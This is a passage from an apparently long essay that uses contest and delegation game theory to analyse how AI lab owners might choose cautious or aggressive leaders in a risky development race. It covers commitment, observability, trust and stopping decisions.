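| 0.1 and 1.9 | 95% and 5% | 50% | 0.475 and 0.025 |

The choice of leaders changes only who gets the prize. The algebra is the same as in Kräkel and Sliwka's contest between two firms, except that danger replaces spending. At the extreme, one side leaves the race, which is the kind of outcome Kräkel also found.

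Brandauer and Englmaier (2006) reached a similar result for politics in *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests Between Groups*. In their model, two countries dispute a foreign policy issue, and each elects a politician who then decides, based on personal preferences, how much to spend on winning. Voters differ in how much they care about the issue, and the median voter, with as many voters who care more as care less, in effect chooses the politician. If the two countries' median voters care equally, there is again a range of equilibria with the same total spending.

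The two-lab model doesn't determine which row of the table will occur, so the order of appointments could matter. Brandauer and Englmaier find that a country that chooses first picks its most radical politician and the other responds with a milder one. Similarly, if owner 1 appoints first, owner 2 will choose 2k − m₁, so owner 1 does best with the leader who minds the hazard least. Brandauer and Englmaier mention the hawkish Ronald Reagan taking office in 1981 and the dovish Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 as possible examples from the Cold War, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

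### When a disaster costs more than the prize

A disaster in the second model only takes away a prize that the owner might have won, which seems far too mild for an AI catastrophe. Suppose that it also costs each owner L, on the same scale as the prize. Owner 1's payoff becomes the chance of winning times the chance of survival, minus L times the risk of disaster. Setting the effect of a small change in m₁ to zero gives

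$$m_2\,\bigl[(1+L)M-2k\bigr] = L\,k\,M$$

Owner 2's condition is the same except that m₁ replaces m₂. Both conditions have the same nonzero right-hand side, so m₁ and m₂ must be equal. Substituting M = 2m₁ then gives m₁ = k. However small L is, both owners want leaders who see the hazard as it is, and the lopsided pairs disappear. When L is 1, total speed halves and the risk of disaster is 25%.

This equilibrium is fragile, though, because after a small deviation, each best reply moves the two owners further from accurate leaders. Suppose k and L are both 1 and owner 2 appoints someone slightly too cautious, at 1.1. Owner 1's best reply is a leader at 0.73. If owner 2 could then choose again, its best reply would be 2.41.

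The result also assumes that owners can find a leader with any attitude. If the available candidates range only from 0.5 to 1.5, the pair (0.5, 1.5) is an equilibrium again, with payoffs of 0.31 and −0.06. Replacing owner 2's cautious leader with an accurate one would lower its payoff to −0.11, because extra speed against an aggressive rival gains little and adds to a danger that owner 2 wants to avoid. A loss beyond the prize therefore removes the lopsided outcomes only when the range of candidates does not limit either owner's choice, and in practice boards have few candidates to choose from.

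The total risk in such a lopsided outcome depends on which candidates are available. With candidates from 0.5 to 1.5, it stays at 25%. If one very cautious candidate at 3 were available, owner 2 would hire that person and the risk would fall to 14%. If instead the boldest candidate were at 0.25 and the most cautious at 1.5, the risk would rise to 29%.

### Front-runners and laggards

Two labs are rarely evenly matched. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) studies two unequal players who spend effort to win a prize. If the favourite, who is more likely than not to win, can commit first, it commits to more effort than it would otherwise make, while an underdog that can commit first commits to less.

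This is because, as Kirkegaard (2024) explains in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, the favourite in such contests treats efforts as strategic complements, while the underdog treats them as substitutes. A tennis player who is slightly ahead tries harder when the opponent does, while one who is well behind may give up. The underdog therefore eases off if the favourite commits to more effort, and the favourite can relax if the underdog commits to less.

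This suggests that the owner of an AI lab that is ahead wants an aggressive leader, while the owner of one that is behind wants a cautious leader. The second model supports this, with one qualification. Suppose each unit of lab 1's speed counts 1.2 times as much towards winning as a unit of lab 2's, but is equally dangerous. With k and L set to 1, the results are as follows.

| | Risk added by labs 1 and 2 | Total risk | Payoffs of owners 1 and 2 |
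|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaders see the hazard accurately | 12.2% and 12.7% | 25% | 0.152 and 0.101 |
| Only the front-runner's owner picks a leader strategically | 16.5% and 12.2% | 29% | 0.155 and −0.015 |
| Only the laggard's owner does | 11.9% and 9.9% | 22% | 0.244 and 0.102 |

The front-runner's owner hires a leader who estimates the hazard at about 70% of its true level, which gains the owner very little and makes the race more dangerous. The laggard's owner hires one who estimates it at about 126%. This owner also gains very little, but the race becomes safer and the front-runner's owner gains a lot. If someone outside the labs could influence one appointment, the laggard's would be easier to make more cautious, because its owner already has a small reason to agree.

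Dixit's result carries over to this race only if the owners lose more than the prize in a disaster, so it depends on L. If they lose only the prize, neither owner has a reason to choose anyone but an accurate leader, even when one lab has a technical lead. Each lab's reaction curve is still flat where the two curves meet, because a faster rival makes winning less likely in the same proportion as it makes speed more attractive.

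In the table, only one owner chooses at a time. When both choose, Brandauer and Englmaier find that the side that cares more sends its most radical candidate and the other sends someone milder than its median voter. Suppose winning is worth 120 to one side and 80 to the other. If they compete for themselves, they spend 28.8 and 19.2. If the most radical candidate on the side that cares more values winning at 240, the other side does best to send someone who values it at 48. The two candidates then spend 33.3 and 6.7.

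When both sides can delegate, total spending falls from 48 to 40. The favourite's payoff rises from 43.2 to 66.7, while the underdog's falls from 12.8 to 6.7. If only the favourite can delegate, total spending rises to 60, because the underdog cannot appoint a milder leader and so cannot back down as far. If only the underdog can delegate, total spending falls to 40 and both sides gain.

In Brandauer and Englmaier's model, a side that cares only slightly more than its opponent still sends its most radical candidate, so a small shift in which side cares more could reverse the two roles. A tight budget limits the effect, because an extreme candidate can't spend money the country doesn't have. An AI lab that can't get more chips is similarly limited, even if its leader wants to race.

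Brandauer and Englmaier also suggest that firms could choose leaders to reduce competition. If two firms compete in two markets, each could appoint a chief executive who strongly prefers a different one of the two. Each firm might then face little competition in the market its leader prefers. Two AI labs could conceivably do this with coding tools and drug discovery, for example, but not if both still needed the most capable general system.

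### What the contest result depends on

Kirkegaard shows that Dixit's result holds across a wide family of contests in which luck affects performance, as long as both players turn effort into performance in the same way. They can still differ in their costs or in how much they want to win. If they turn effort into performance differently, the favourite may no longer treat efforts as complements. Kirkegaard gives the example of product developers, one of whom is better at unusual ideas and so has more variable results. The same would apply to a race between an AI lab betting on an unproven method and one scaling up a familiar method, so predictions about their leaders would be much less secure.

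The effect of choosing an aggressive leader also depends on whether the front-runner's work holds the laggard back. In the standard formula, a player's chance of winning is its share of total effort. Sorokin and Matros (2026) point out in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that this formula assumes suppression, where more effort by the player in front makes the other player's effort less effective. Their model also allows empowerment, where it makes the other player's effort more effective. This could happen if a laggard copies the leading lab's published methods or trains on its products' answers. An aggressive leader at the front-running lab might then help the laggard catch up instead of discouraging it.

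*Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (Possajennikov, 2008) proves that a player in a contest between two equals gains nothing by committing to any level of effort, as long as extra effort brings no increasing returns. But it cites an earlier finding by Baye and Shin that a player can gain by committing when small differences in effort have a large effect on who wins. For example, if the chance of winning depends on effort raised to the power 1.5, a player who puts in twice the rival's effort is 2.8 times as likely to win, rather than twice as likely, so commitment can help.

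The effect also depends on how the leader differs from the owner. Leaders in the second model misjudge the danger, but an owner might instead look for someone who overestimates what extra speed can achieve. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that a little of this overconfidence raises everyone's effort, but when overconfidence is high relative to the number of players, adding more lowers effort. A very overconfident leader presumably thinks winning takes little work. An owner who hires the most self-assured candidate to frighten a rival might therefore get a slower lab.

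*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested part of the theory in an experiment. Favourites who moved first committed to more effort than in the equilibrium without commitment, and underdogs often chose the best reply. Total spending was significantly higher than in that equilibrium, and Shogren and Baik call the behaviour only partially consistent with the predictions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found weak evidence against trailing players holding back, but its design included neither commitment nor a shared hazard, which are the laggard's two main reasons to hold back.

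### A third lab

The second model's calmer results apply to races between two labs. Dixit finds that with many players, each one commits to too much effort if no rival has a better-than-even chance of winning. Three evenly matched labs meet that condition, because each has a one-in-three chance. Each lab is an underdog against the other two combined, and slows down if one of them speeds up. Possajennikov also shows that being able to commit changes the outcome of a contest between equals when there are more than two players.

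In the second model, this means every owner hires someone who underestimates the hazard. The table gives the risk of disaster when all labs are equal and all owners make the same choice. In the last two columns, a disaster also causes each owner a loss equal to the value of the prize.

| Number of labs | Accurate leaders, only the prize lost | Chosen leaders, only the prize lost | Accurate leaders, extra loss | Chosen leaders, extra loss |
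|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 90% | 38% | 64% |

With three labs and only the prize at stake, the owners hire leaders who see the hazard as five sixths of its true size. Five sixths is also the weight that Kräkel and Sliwka's owners put on costs. With the extra loss, the chosen leaders see the hazard as only two thirds of its true size. A worse disaster lowers the risk in every row, but strategic appointments now undo more of that reduction. Each owner would like the other labs to be the ones that slow down, and gains more from pushing them to do so when a disaster is worse.

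This result assumes that the labs are equal and that each chooses its own leader. An owner with stakes in several of them would choose more cautious leaders, as in the first model. An early lead would also change the result if it made one lab more likely than not to win, because its rivals might then do better with cautious leaders.

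## Leaders whom rivals believe will never stop

In the calculations above, each lab knew exactly what kind of leader the other had. In practice, a lab's leaders have to guess how a rival's chief executive would behave as the danger grew, and whether that person would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that doubt on this point can keep two firms racing towards a disaster that both would rather avoid.

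### A race that firms leave for good

Two firms advance their technology at the same pace, and a firm that stops can't start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, firms could change speed at any time. Only developing the technology creates danger, not using it, so a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. As in the earlier model, the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

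Going further raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but exposes all of them to some risk of loss. If two firms are level and one believes its rival is about to stop, it will still want to continue as long as the percentage gain from its own progress exceeds the risk. The point where the gain equals the risk is a ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm ever goes past it if each sees at once when the other stops. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. There is also a floor, which is how far the more advanced firm would go if its rival had made no progress. It always goes at least that far.

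In one of their examples, the firms share a market and the more advanced firm gets the larger share. If the unit of time is a year, the hazard starts at a rate of 20% a year and grows by about half each year. When the two firms are equally advanced, progress raises profits at a rate of 80% a year. The hazard reaches that rate after about 3.5 years, which is the ceiling, and the floor is at about 1.9 years. By their formulas, the chance of disaster is 44% if the race ends at the floor and 78% if it ends at the ceiling.

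The ceiling exists only because stopping ends the danger. If the finished technology stayed dangerous, a firm would face the existing risk whether or not it stopped, and only a further increase in risk could deter it. In the same example, two firms that were level in the race would then always gain by going further. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, since firms already facing a severe risk have little future profit to protect.

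### Learning late that a rival has stopped

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stopped falls behind during the delay and still faces the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If it is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer that the other stop first. When the delay is very short, this waiting takes them only slightly past the ceiling.

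The values below, in years of current profit, come from another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which the firms are already at the ceiling. A year of progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25%. Disaster strikes after one year of racing on average, and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. Future profits lose value at 10% a year.

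| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |
| The firm stops first and its rival stops on noticing | 3.24 |
| The rival has stopped and the firm stops on noticing | 5.45 |
| Both stop now | 10 |

When each firm is sure the other is rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, because racing is so dangerous here.

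### Three levels of trust

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. The idea comes from a 1982 model of predatory competition by Kreps and Wilson. Let p be the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational, and so able to stop. Stopping first is better than racing forever if

$$3.24\,p + 0.74\,(1-p) \ge 1.18$$

which requires p to be at least about 17%.

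The firms might instead both stop at a known moment. A firm that expects this could still keep going until it had proof that the other had stopped. Stopping on time is better than waiting for proof if

$$10\,p + 0.74\,(1-p) \ge 5.45\,p + 1.18\,(1-p)$$

which requires p to be at least about 9%. These two thresholds give three zones.

- With trust below 9%, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
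- With trust between 9% and 17%, rational firms may both stop at once, or they may race to disaster because neither will go first.
- With trust above 17%, endless racing is no longer a certainty in any equilibrium. If both firms are in fact rational, the chance that they never stop is at most (0.21/ℓ)², where ℓ is the odds p/(1 − p). This limit is 24% when p is 30%, and 4% when p is 50%.

The reassuring figures in the last zone apply only when both firms are rational. If each firm really has a 50% chance of being crazy, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, and a single crazy firm makes disaster certain.

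The thresholds are low because racing in this example is close to suicidal. Suppose instead that progress adds 10% a year to a firm's own profit and takes 5% from its rival's, and that the hazard is 12% a year. By the same formulas, firms then race to disaster in every equilibrium unless each thinks the other is at least 53% likely to be rational, and the middle zone disappears. A smaller danger makes stopping less urgent, so a firm needs more confidence that its rival will stop too.

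### Why faster monitoring can first do harm

A firm that stops first benefits if its rival learns of this quickly, because the rival then follows sooner. But quicker news also means that each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop together. Similarly, two suspicious collectors who have agreed to swap paintings by post may each prefer to wait and check if tracking will show within the hour whether the other has sent a parcel.

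In the main example, suppose trust is about 8%. If news takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, rational firms can stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof is too tempting but stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Faster news does harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%, so this result is a weak argument against monitoring in general. It matters more for labs that distrust each other deeply and are considering a modest improvement in monitoring.

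### What an appointment does to a rival's trust

We can use Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs to work out what happens if a board hires a leader with a reputation for never stopping, although their model doesn't cover appointments and assumes the two firms trust each other equally.

Suppose two labs at the ceiling have leaders who are willing to stop and trust each other completely. They can stop together, and each owner gets 10. Lab 1's board then appoints a new leader, and lab 2's leaders think there is only a 5% chance that this person will ever stop. Lab 2's leaders will now keep going until they see proof that lab 1 has stopped. If the new leader is in fact willing to stop, lab 1 does best to stop first and wait for lab 2 to notice. Lab 1's owner then gets 3.24 and lab 2's gets 5.45.

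| Owners of labs 1 and 2 | Lab 2's leader is trusted to stop | Lab 2's leader is thought never to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1's leader is trusted to stop | 10 and 10 | 5.45 and 3.24 |
| Lab 1's leader is thought never to stop | 3.24 and 5.45 | 1.18 and 1.18 |

Each owner does better with a trusted leader, whatever the other owner does, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who really would never stop is worse still, because even if lab 2 stopped at once, lab 1 would race on alone until disaster struck, an outcome worth only 1.67 to lab 1's owner.

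The racer fails to scare lab 2 into stopping because lab 2 would get 0.74 if it stopped alone and 1.18 if it kept racing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that going further always raises a firm's own profit, even when the firm is behind, and that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage by which it does so. A firm that is losing the race therefore has no reason to drop out.

A leader can also be too willing to stop. In the earlier example with a ceiling at 3.5 years, if lab 1's leader stops after one year, lab 2 continues alone to 2.3 years and takes 79% of the market. Compared with a race in which both labs reach the ceiling, lab 1's value falls from 3.6 to 1.9, lab 2's rises from 3.6 to 7.1, and the chance of disaster falls from 78% to 54%. An owner who cared only about profit would want a leader whom the rival expects to stop at the ceiling and no earlier. A board that counted harm to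 outsiders might accept the loss in value because disaster is less likely.

At the ceiling, stopping second is worth more than stopping first, so a rival may hold out against a leader who seems certain to stop first. A known date would make holding out much less tempting, since stopping together is worth 10 and waiting for proof is worth only 5.45.

All of this assumes that firms stop permanently. If a new chief executive could restart the work, the argument for the ceiling would fail. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat to resume could then keep firms racing past the ceiling or persuade them to stop well before it.

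### Driving a rival out

There is a stronger case for choosing a leader whom rivals believe will never stop if staying in the race costs more than second place is worth. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that pay for research until one of them makes a discovery. The longer a firm has worked, the more likely it is to succeed. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both firms kept going to the end, each would expect a loss.

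In this race, even a tiny head start drives the other firm out. The front-runner will be the first to reach a point where it can expect to profit even if both firms carry on. From then on it will never quit, so the follower would only lose money by staying. The follower foresees this and drops out at once.

The follower stays in the race only if it has some hope of taking the lead, perhaps by making an early breakthrough or by catching up while its rival can't see what it is doing. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, and a firm that falls far behind gives up. Fudenberg and colleagues find that as the delay in seeing a rival's research shrinks to zero, even the smallest lead again becomes decisive.

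They also remark that if firms could commit to research "no matter what", the firm that started later could drive out the one ahead. A leader who will never quit might provide that commitment. Suppose one firm alone would earn 30, but two would each lose 10. A firm that is certain its rival will never quit does better to leave and earn nothing. The laggard's owner gains most from such a leader, because the front-runner can win without one. In Dixit's contests, by contrast, an underdog did best to commit to less effort. The advice differs because effort here is all or nothing, and one firm's persistence can drive out the other. But if both owners appoint leaders who never quit, each loses 10.

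In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), firms choose how hard to work. The front-runner works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. In the earlier *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. So an aggressive leader might discourage the other side by opening a wide gap, but could make the race fiercer by only narrowing an existing one.

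Laboratory tests give mixed support to the idea that rivals who fall behind give up. An experiment that shares its title with the 1987 paper *Racing with uncertainty* found that front-runners did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and that the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, average effort was highest among players who were level, lower among those ahead and lowest among those behind. Falling behind seems to discourage players somewhat, but a board could hardly rely on it to make every rival quit.

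The argument applies best to a rival that is spending heavily, has little to gain from second place and doubts that it can catch up. A lab that can sell a second-best system has much less reason to quit. Removing a competitor does little for safety if the remaining lab's leader never stops, because one lab can cause a disaster on its own.

### Leaders biased towards war

A country may gain from a leader who seems too eager to fight, but only if the other side can pay to avoid war. Schelling described a similar advantage in sending an unreasonable agent to negotiate. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) compare the weight a leader puts on the gains from war, relative to its losses, with the weight the country puts on them. The leader's bias is the ratio of the two, so an unbiased leader has a bias of 1.

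In their example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner also takes 40 from the loser. A country can therefore expect to lose 10 by fighting, and an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a bias of B counts the expected gain of 20 as 20B, against an expected loss of 30, and so wants war if B is above 1.5. If an enforceable treaty is possible, this leader accepts peace for a payment t that satisfies

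$$B\,t = 20B - 30$$

A leader with a bias of 2.5 can extract 8, and one with a bias of 3 can extract 10, which is the most the other side will give.

| Gains of countries 1 and 2 | Country 2's leader is unbiased | Country 2's leader has a bias of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's leader is unbiased | 0 and 0 | −8 and 8 |
| Country 1's leader has a bias of 2.5 | 8 and −8 | −10 and −10 |

Each country wants a biased leader if its rival's leader is unbiased. If the rival's leader is already biased, the country does better to give way, so it wants an unbiased leader. This makes the choice different from the prisoner's dilemma in the oligopoly models.

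The strategy can lead to war when a country is uncertain how much the winner would take. Jackson and Morelli consider a country that must choose its leader before it knows whether that amount is 40 or 60. If it turns out to be 60, a leader with a bias of 3 demands too much and war follows. A leader with a bias of 2 always gets a deal, but receives only 5 if the winner would take 40. With their numbers, the country does better with the more biased leader if it thinks 40 is more than 80% likely, even though this means accepting a chance of war of up to 20%. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. It finds that a country able to choose its leader always picks one biased towards war, and that war sometimes comes only after a long delay.

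Jackson and Morelli find that citizens always prefer an unbiased leader if the two sides can't make payments to each other. The leader then decides only between war and peace, and a bias can only lead to decisions that the citizens would not have made. Similarly, a feared leader might win an AI lab's owner a share of a rival's computing power or good terms in a merger, but only if the rival had something to offer and could trust the lab to slow down in return. A leader whom everyone believes will never stop can't credibly promise to slow down.

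### Hawks and doves as peacemakers

A reputation for toughness may also help a leader who later wants to stop. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two distrustful states, one of which has a hawkish party and a more dovish one. When trust is low but continued conflict is costly, a moderate leader from the hawkish party is the most likely to start cooperation, and cooperation started by a hawk is the most likely to last. Doves, however, are better at getting the other side to cooperate in the short run.

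Most explanations of the hawk's advantage rely on the leader's own voters, who know less than the leader about the foreign rival and may suspect that a dove would make peace on any terms. If a hawk favours a deal, they can infer that it's probably a good one. The rival is concerned instead with whether the offer is sincere. In two survey experiments, *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks, 2022) found that foreign doves were better than foreign hawks at winning cooperation from Americans.

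In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Ronald Reagan and Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin needed their hawkish reputations to win support at home. Mikhail Gorbachev and Egyptian president Anwar Sadat did not face the same check from voters, and their dovishness made them attractive partners. Brandauer and Englmaier suggested that Reagan's toughness might have led the Soviet side to choose someone milder. In Goldfien's account, Gorbachev's mildness contributed at least as much to peace as Reagan's toughness did. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially since both paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove.

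Goldfien adds that hawks should have no special advantage with the elites who hold some autocrats to account, because those elites tend to know as much about foreign affairs as the leader does. A well-informed board is more like these elites than like voters. It can judge for itself whether a pause makes sense, so it has little need for the endorsement of a leader who favors racing and can choose the person rivals are most likely to believe. A board that depends on its chief executive for information is closer to the voters in Schultz's model, and it might reasonably trust a proposal to stop more if it came from someone who had always wanted to go faster.

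## Why rivals must see the appointment and expect it to last

A board can choose the person rivals are most likely to believe, but the choice won't affect rivals if they misread that person or expect the board to step in later. Neither problem arose in the 1987 oligopoly models, because managers knew each other's pay rules and owners couldn't change those rules once competition had begun.

### When the terms are secret

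In the earlier quantity example, two owners with sales-minded managers earn 512 each. An owner who openly switched to a profit-maximiser would earn less, because the other firm would expand. But if firm 2 can't see firm 1's contract, it makes its usual 32 units whatever the contract's terms. Owner 1 can then switch to a profit-maximiser, who makes 24 units and earns the firm 576. Owner 2 has the same reason to switch, so both end up with profit-maximising managers and earn 711 each.

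Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that delegation under secret contracts generally does not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes. The result requires everyone to know that some contract would solve the ordinary agency problems, and that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions will typically fail. When they do, terms that an owner writes only to motivate an agent or to share risk may also commit the agent. For example, rivals might guess that a chief executive has a large guaranteed payment, because most do, and so expect bolder behaviour.

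Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, accept that Katz's result creates serious difficulties for the 1980s models, in which firms move at the same time. But they find more room for delegation when players move in turn and the rival can see that its opponent has hired an agent, but not the terms.

In Koçkesen and Ok's example, a proposer makes a responder either a low or a high offer. The low offer gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, and the high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting alone would accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it. If the responder instead pays an agent to reply, the proposer does better with the high offer when the agent is more than 80% likely to refuse a low one. They argue that the proposer should expect a tough agent, since nobody would pay an agent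 just to accept the 1 they could have had for free.

People may not reason this way. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders got less when they used an agent whose terms proposers couldn't see, because proposers expected the agent to give in. The argument also fits AI labs poorly. A lab needs a chief executive anyway, so rivals learn nothing from the fact that it has one. They might learn something if the board passed over a capable deputy and paid a great deal for a famously stubborn outsider.

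Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe cases where hidden delegation benefits the owner. The benefit depends on whether the owner gives the agent incentives or direct instructions, whether the game might be repeated, and how likely the rival is to find out. Repetition could matter for AI labs, because rivals can learn something from one product launch about how a leader will handle the next.

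### When rivals see the appointment unclearly

In *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995), even a slight chance that the rival misperceives the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, which can also describe an appointment. Owner 1 chooses either an aggressive leader or an ordinary one who shares the owner's goals, and lab 2 then backs off or keeps its pace. Each cell gives owner 1's payoff, then lab 2's.

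| | Lab 2 backs off | Lab 2 keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive leader | 5 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Ordinary leader | 6 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

If lab 2 always sees the appointment correctly, it backs off from an aggressive leader and keeps its pace against an ordinary one. Owner 1 therefore appoints the aggressive leader and gets 5 rather than 4.

Now suppose lab 2's information is wrong 1% of the time. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning those in which nobody leaves a choice to chance, owner 1 appoints an ordinary leader. Lab 2 is certain of this and ignores any report of an aggressive leader, so owner 1 has no reason to appoint one. Appointing an aggressive leader isn't an equilibrium, because if lab 2 were certain of that choice, it would treat any report of an ordinary leader as a mistake and back off anyway. Owner 1 could then appoint an ordinary leader and get 6.

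Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that the advantage survives if players can randomise. If lab 2's information is wrong 1% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which owner 1 appoints the aggressive leader 99% of the time. Lab 2 always backs off when it hears of an aggressive leader, and about half the time when it hears of an ordinary one. Owner 1's average payoff is 4.99, and it is still 4.88 when the error rate is 10%. Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium exists as long as the information is right at least three quarters of the time.

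It's less clear that players would reach this equilibrium. Schlag (2001) reports that almost all the learning processes studied can lead to the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this on three groups of economics students, each with 20 first movers.

| Chance that the second mover gets false information | First movers who committed in round 1 | First movers who committed in round 5 |
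|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In an extra session with 10% errors, 3 of 11 first movers committed in the first round and 9 of 11 in the tenth. Second movers mostly believed the information they received, ignoring it in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated a commitment. Huck and Müller suggest that the players with perfect information got bored, which would explain why they committed less often than those facing 1% errors.

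These results are strong evidence against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players. But a board may appoint only one or two chief executives in a decade, so the first round is probably the better comparison. A 10% error rate did discourage commitment in that round.

Uncertainty about the owner may also restore the advantage. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studies a first mover with private information. Suppose, in the appointment example, that 20% of owners would choose an ordinary leader for reasons of their own, and that lab 2's information is wrong 10% of the time. If all the other owners choose an aggressive leader, a report of an ordinary one is 69% likely to be true, so lab 2 acts on it. Those other owners then get 4.8 on average from an aggressive leader and 4.2 from an ordinary one, so they all choose the aggressive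 leader without randomising. Boards have many private reasons for preferring a candidate, so slight noise seems a minor threat to this kind of commitment.

Having to pay for the information may be a bigger problem. *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (Morgan and Vardy, 2007) shows that commitment in a contest loses all its value if the rival faces even a small cost to observe the first mover's effort. A rival that can predict the effort has no reason to pay to observe it, and if the rival won't observe it, the first mover has no reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to quantity and price competition, but finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

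There are exceptions for rational players too. Morgan and Vardy find that commitment keeps its value in tournaments where the rival can pay to see how effective the effort was. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium that fully preserves that value when the rival can buy more precise information. A rival lab can easily learn a chief executive's name, but finding out how that person behaves under pressure takes more work.

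### Changing the contract in private

Even if rivals have read the contract, the owner and the manager may later change it. After a rival has cut its output, for example, an owner can gain by privately paying an aggressive manager to cut output too. Koçkesen and Ok note that if changing the terms costs nothing, and the owner and the manager know the same things, delegation no longer commits the owner to anything, whether or not rivals can see the contract.

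Making the terms costly to change can restore the commitment. In the bargaining example, a responder who receives a low offer could gain 1 by telling the tough agent to accept it. If new terms cost at least 1, the responder keeps the original ones, and the proposer has reason to take the threat seriously. Koçkesen and Ok assume that new terms cost as much as the original contract, so that cost plus the agent's pay must stay below 4, the most the responder can gain by hiring an agent.

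Agents' private information can also make an announced contract matter, even when nobody expects it to be the final one. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models two owners who announce contracts in public but can always renegotiate in secret, while each agent knows something that the owner doesn't. Whether the announcements still influence the other side depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements, and on how the opponent's actions directly affect each owner.

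### Contracts that support cooperation

Contracts that everyone knows can do more than make a manager aggressive or restrained. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that they can make any Pareto optimal outcome the unique equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one owner better off without making another worse off.

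A simple example, which is not theirs, illustrates how this can work. Each owner gets 3 if both labs go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one lab races, its owner gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Owners who ran their own labs would both race. Suppose instead that each owner hires a leader who earns a bonus for matching the other lab's pace, and a larger one if both go slowly. Both leaders can then go slowly, each expecting the other to do the same. An owner who openly replaced this contract with an order to race would get 1 rather than 3, because the other leader would race too.

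If the owner could make the change secretly, the other leader would keep going slowly and the owner would get 4. Both owners would be tempted to do this, so cooperation would break down. Even with visible contracts, these particular bonuses don't guarantee a slow race, because both leaders might race if each expected the other to.

A board could look for someone known to show restraint when a rival does and to speed up when the rival does. That reputation is easier to recognise than the exact weight a leader gives to a rival's profit. But the leader also has to know how fast the other lab is moving, and labs keep much of their work secret.

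### A person instead of a contract

A leader's temperament is harder to change in secret than a contract. If a board appoints someone who has spent years arguing for longer safety tests, it can't change that person's convictions through a private agreement. Rivals can also study a leader's career more easily than a confidential pay agreement.

But a board can secretly pay a leader to act against those convictions. In the first small race model, an aggressive leader goes faster than the owner would like. If the leader and the owner put the same money value on each unit of their own payoffs, the secret deal with the largest joint gain would remove half of the extra speed. If the leader put only a tenth of the owner's value on each unit, the deal would remove about 91% of it. A leader who cares little about money therefore makes a firmer commitment than one who likes speed just as much but would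 slow down for a small payment.

Candidates can also pretend to be more aggressive or cautious than they are. A board that wants to frighten a rival has reason to describe any new chief executive as a fierce competitor, and someone who wants the job may play along. In the same model, a rival that thinks there is an even chance the leader is pretending adjusts its speed only half as much as it would if it were sure the leader was sincere. A record of choices that required sacrifice is more convincing than an interview. Someone who once delayed a profitable product for safety reasons has given better evidence of caution than someone who has only praised caution.

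Even an accurate record may mislead, because a person who was cautious at a small company may behave differently when competing for a much larger prize. The board, the rival or both could misjudge the candidate. If only the board is wrong, the rival responds to the leader's real character and the board gets a reaction it didn't plan for. If only the rival is wrong, the board has appointed a leader whose goals differ from its own and gets no useful effect in return.

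### How hard the leader should be to remove

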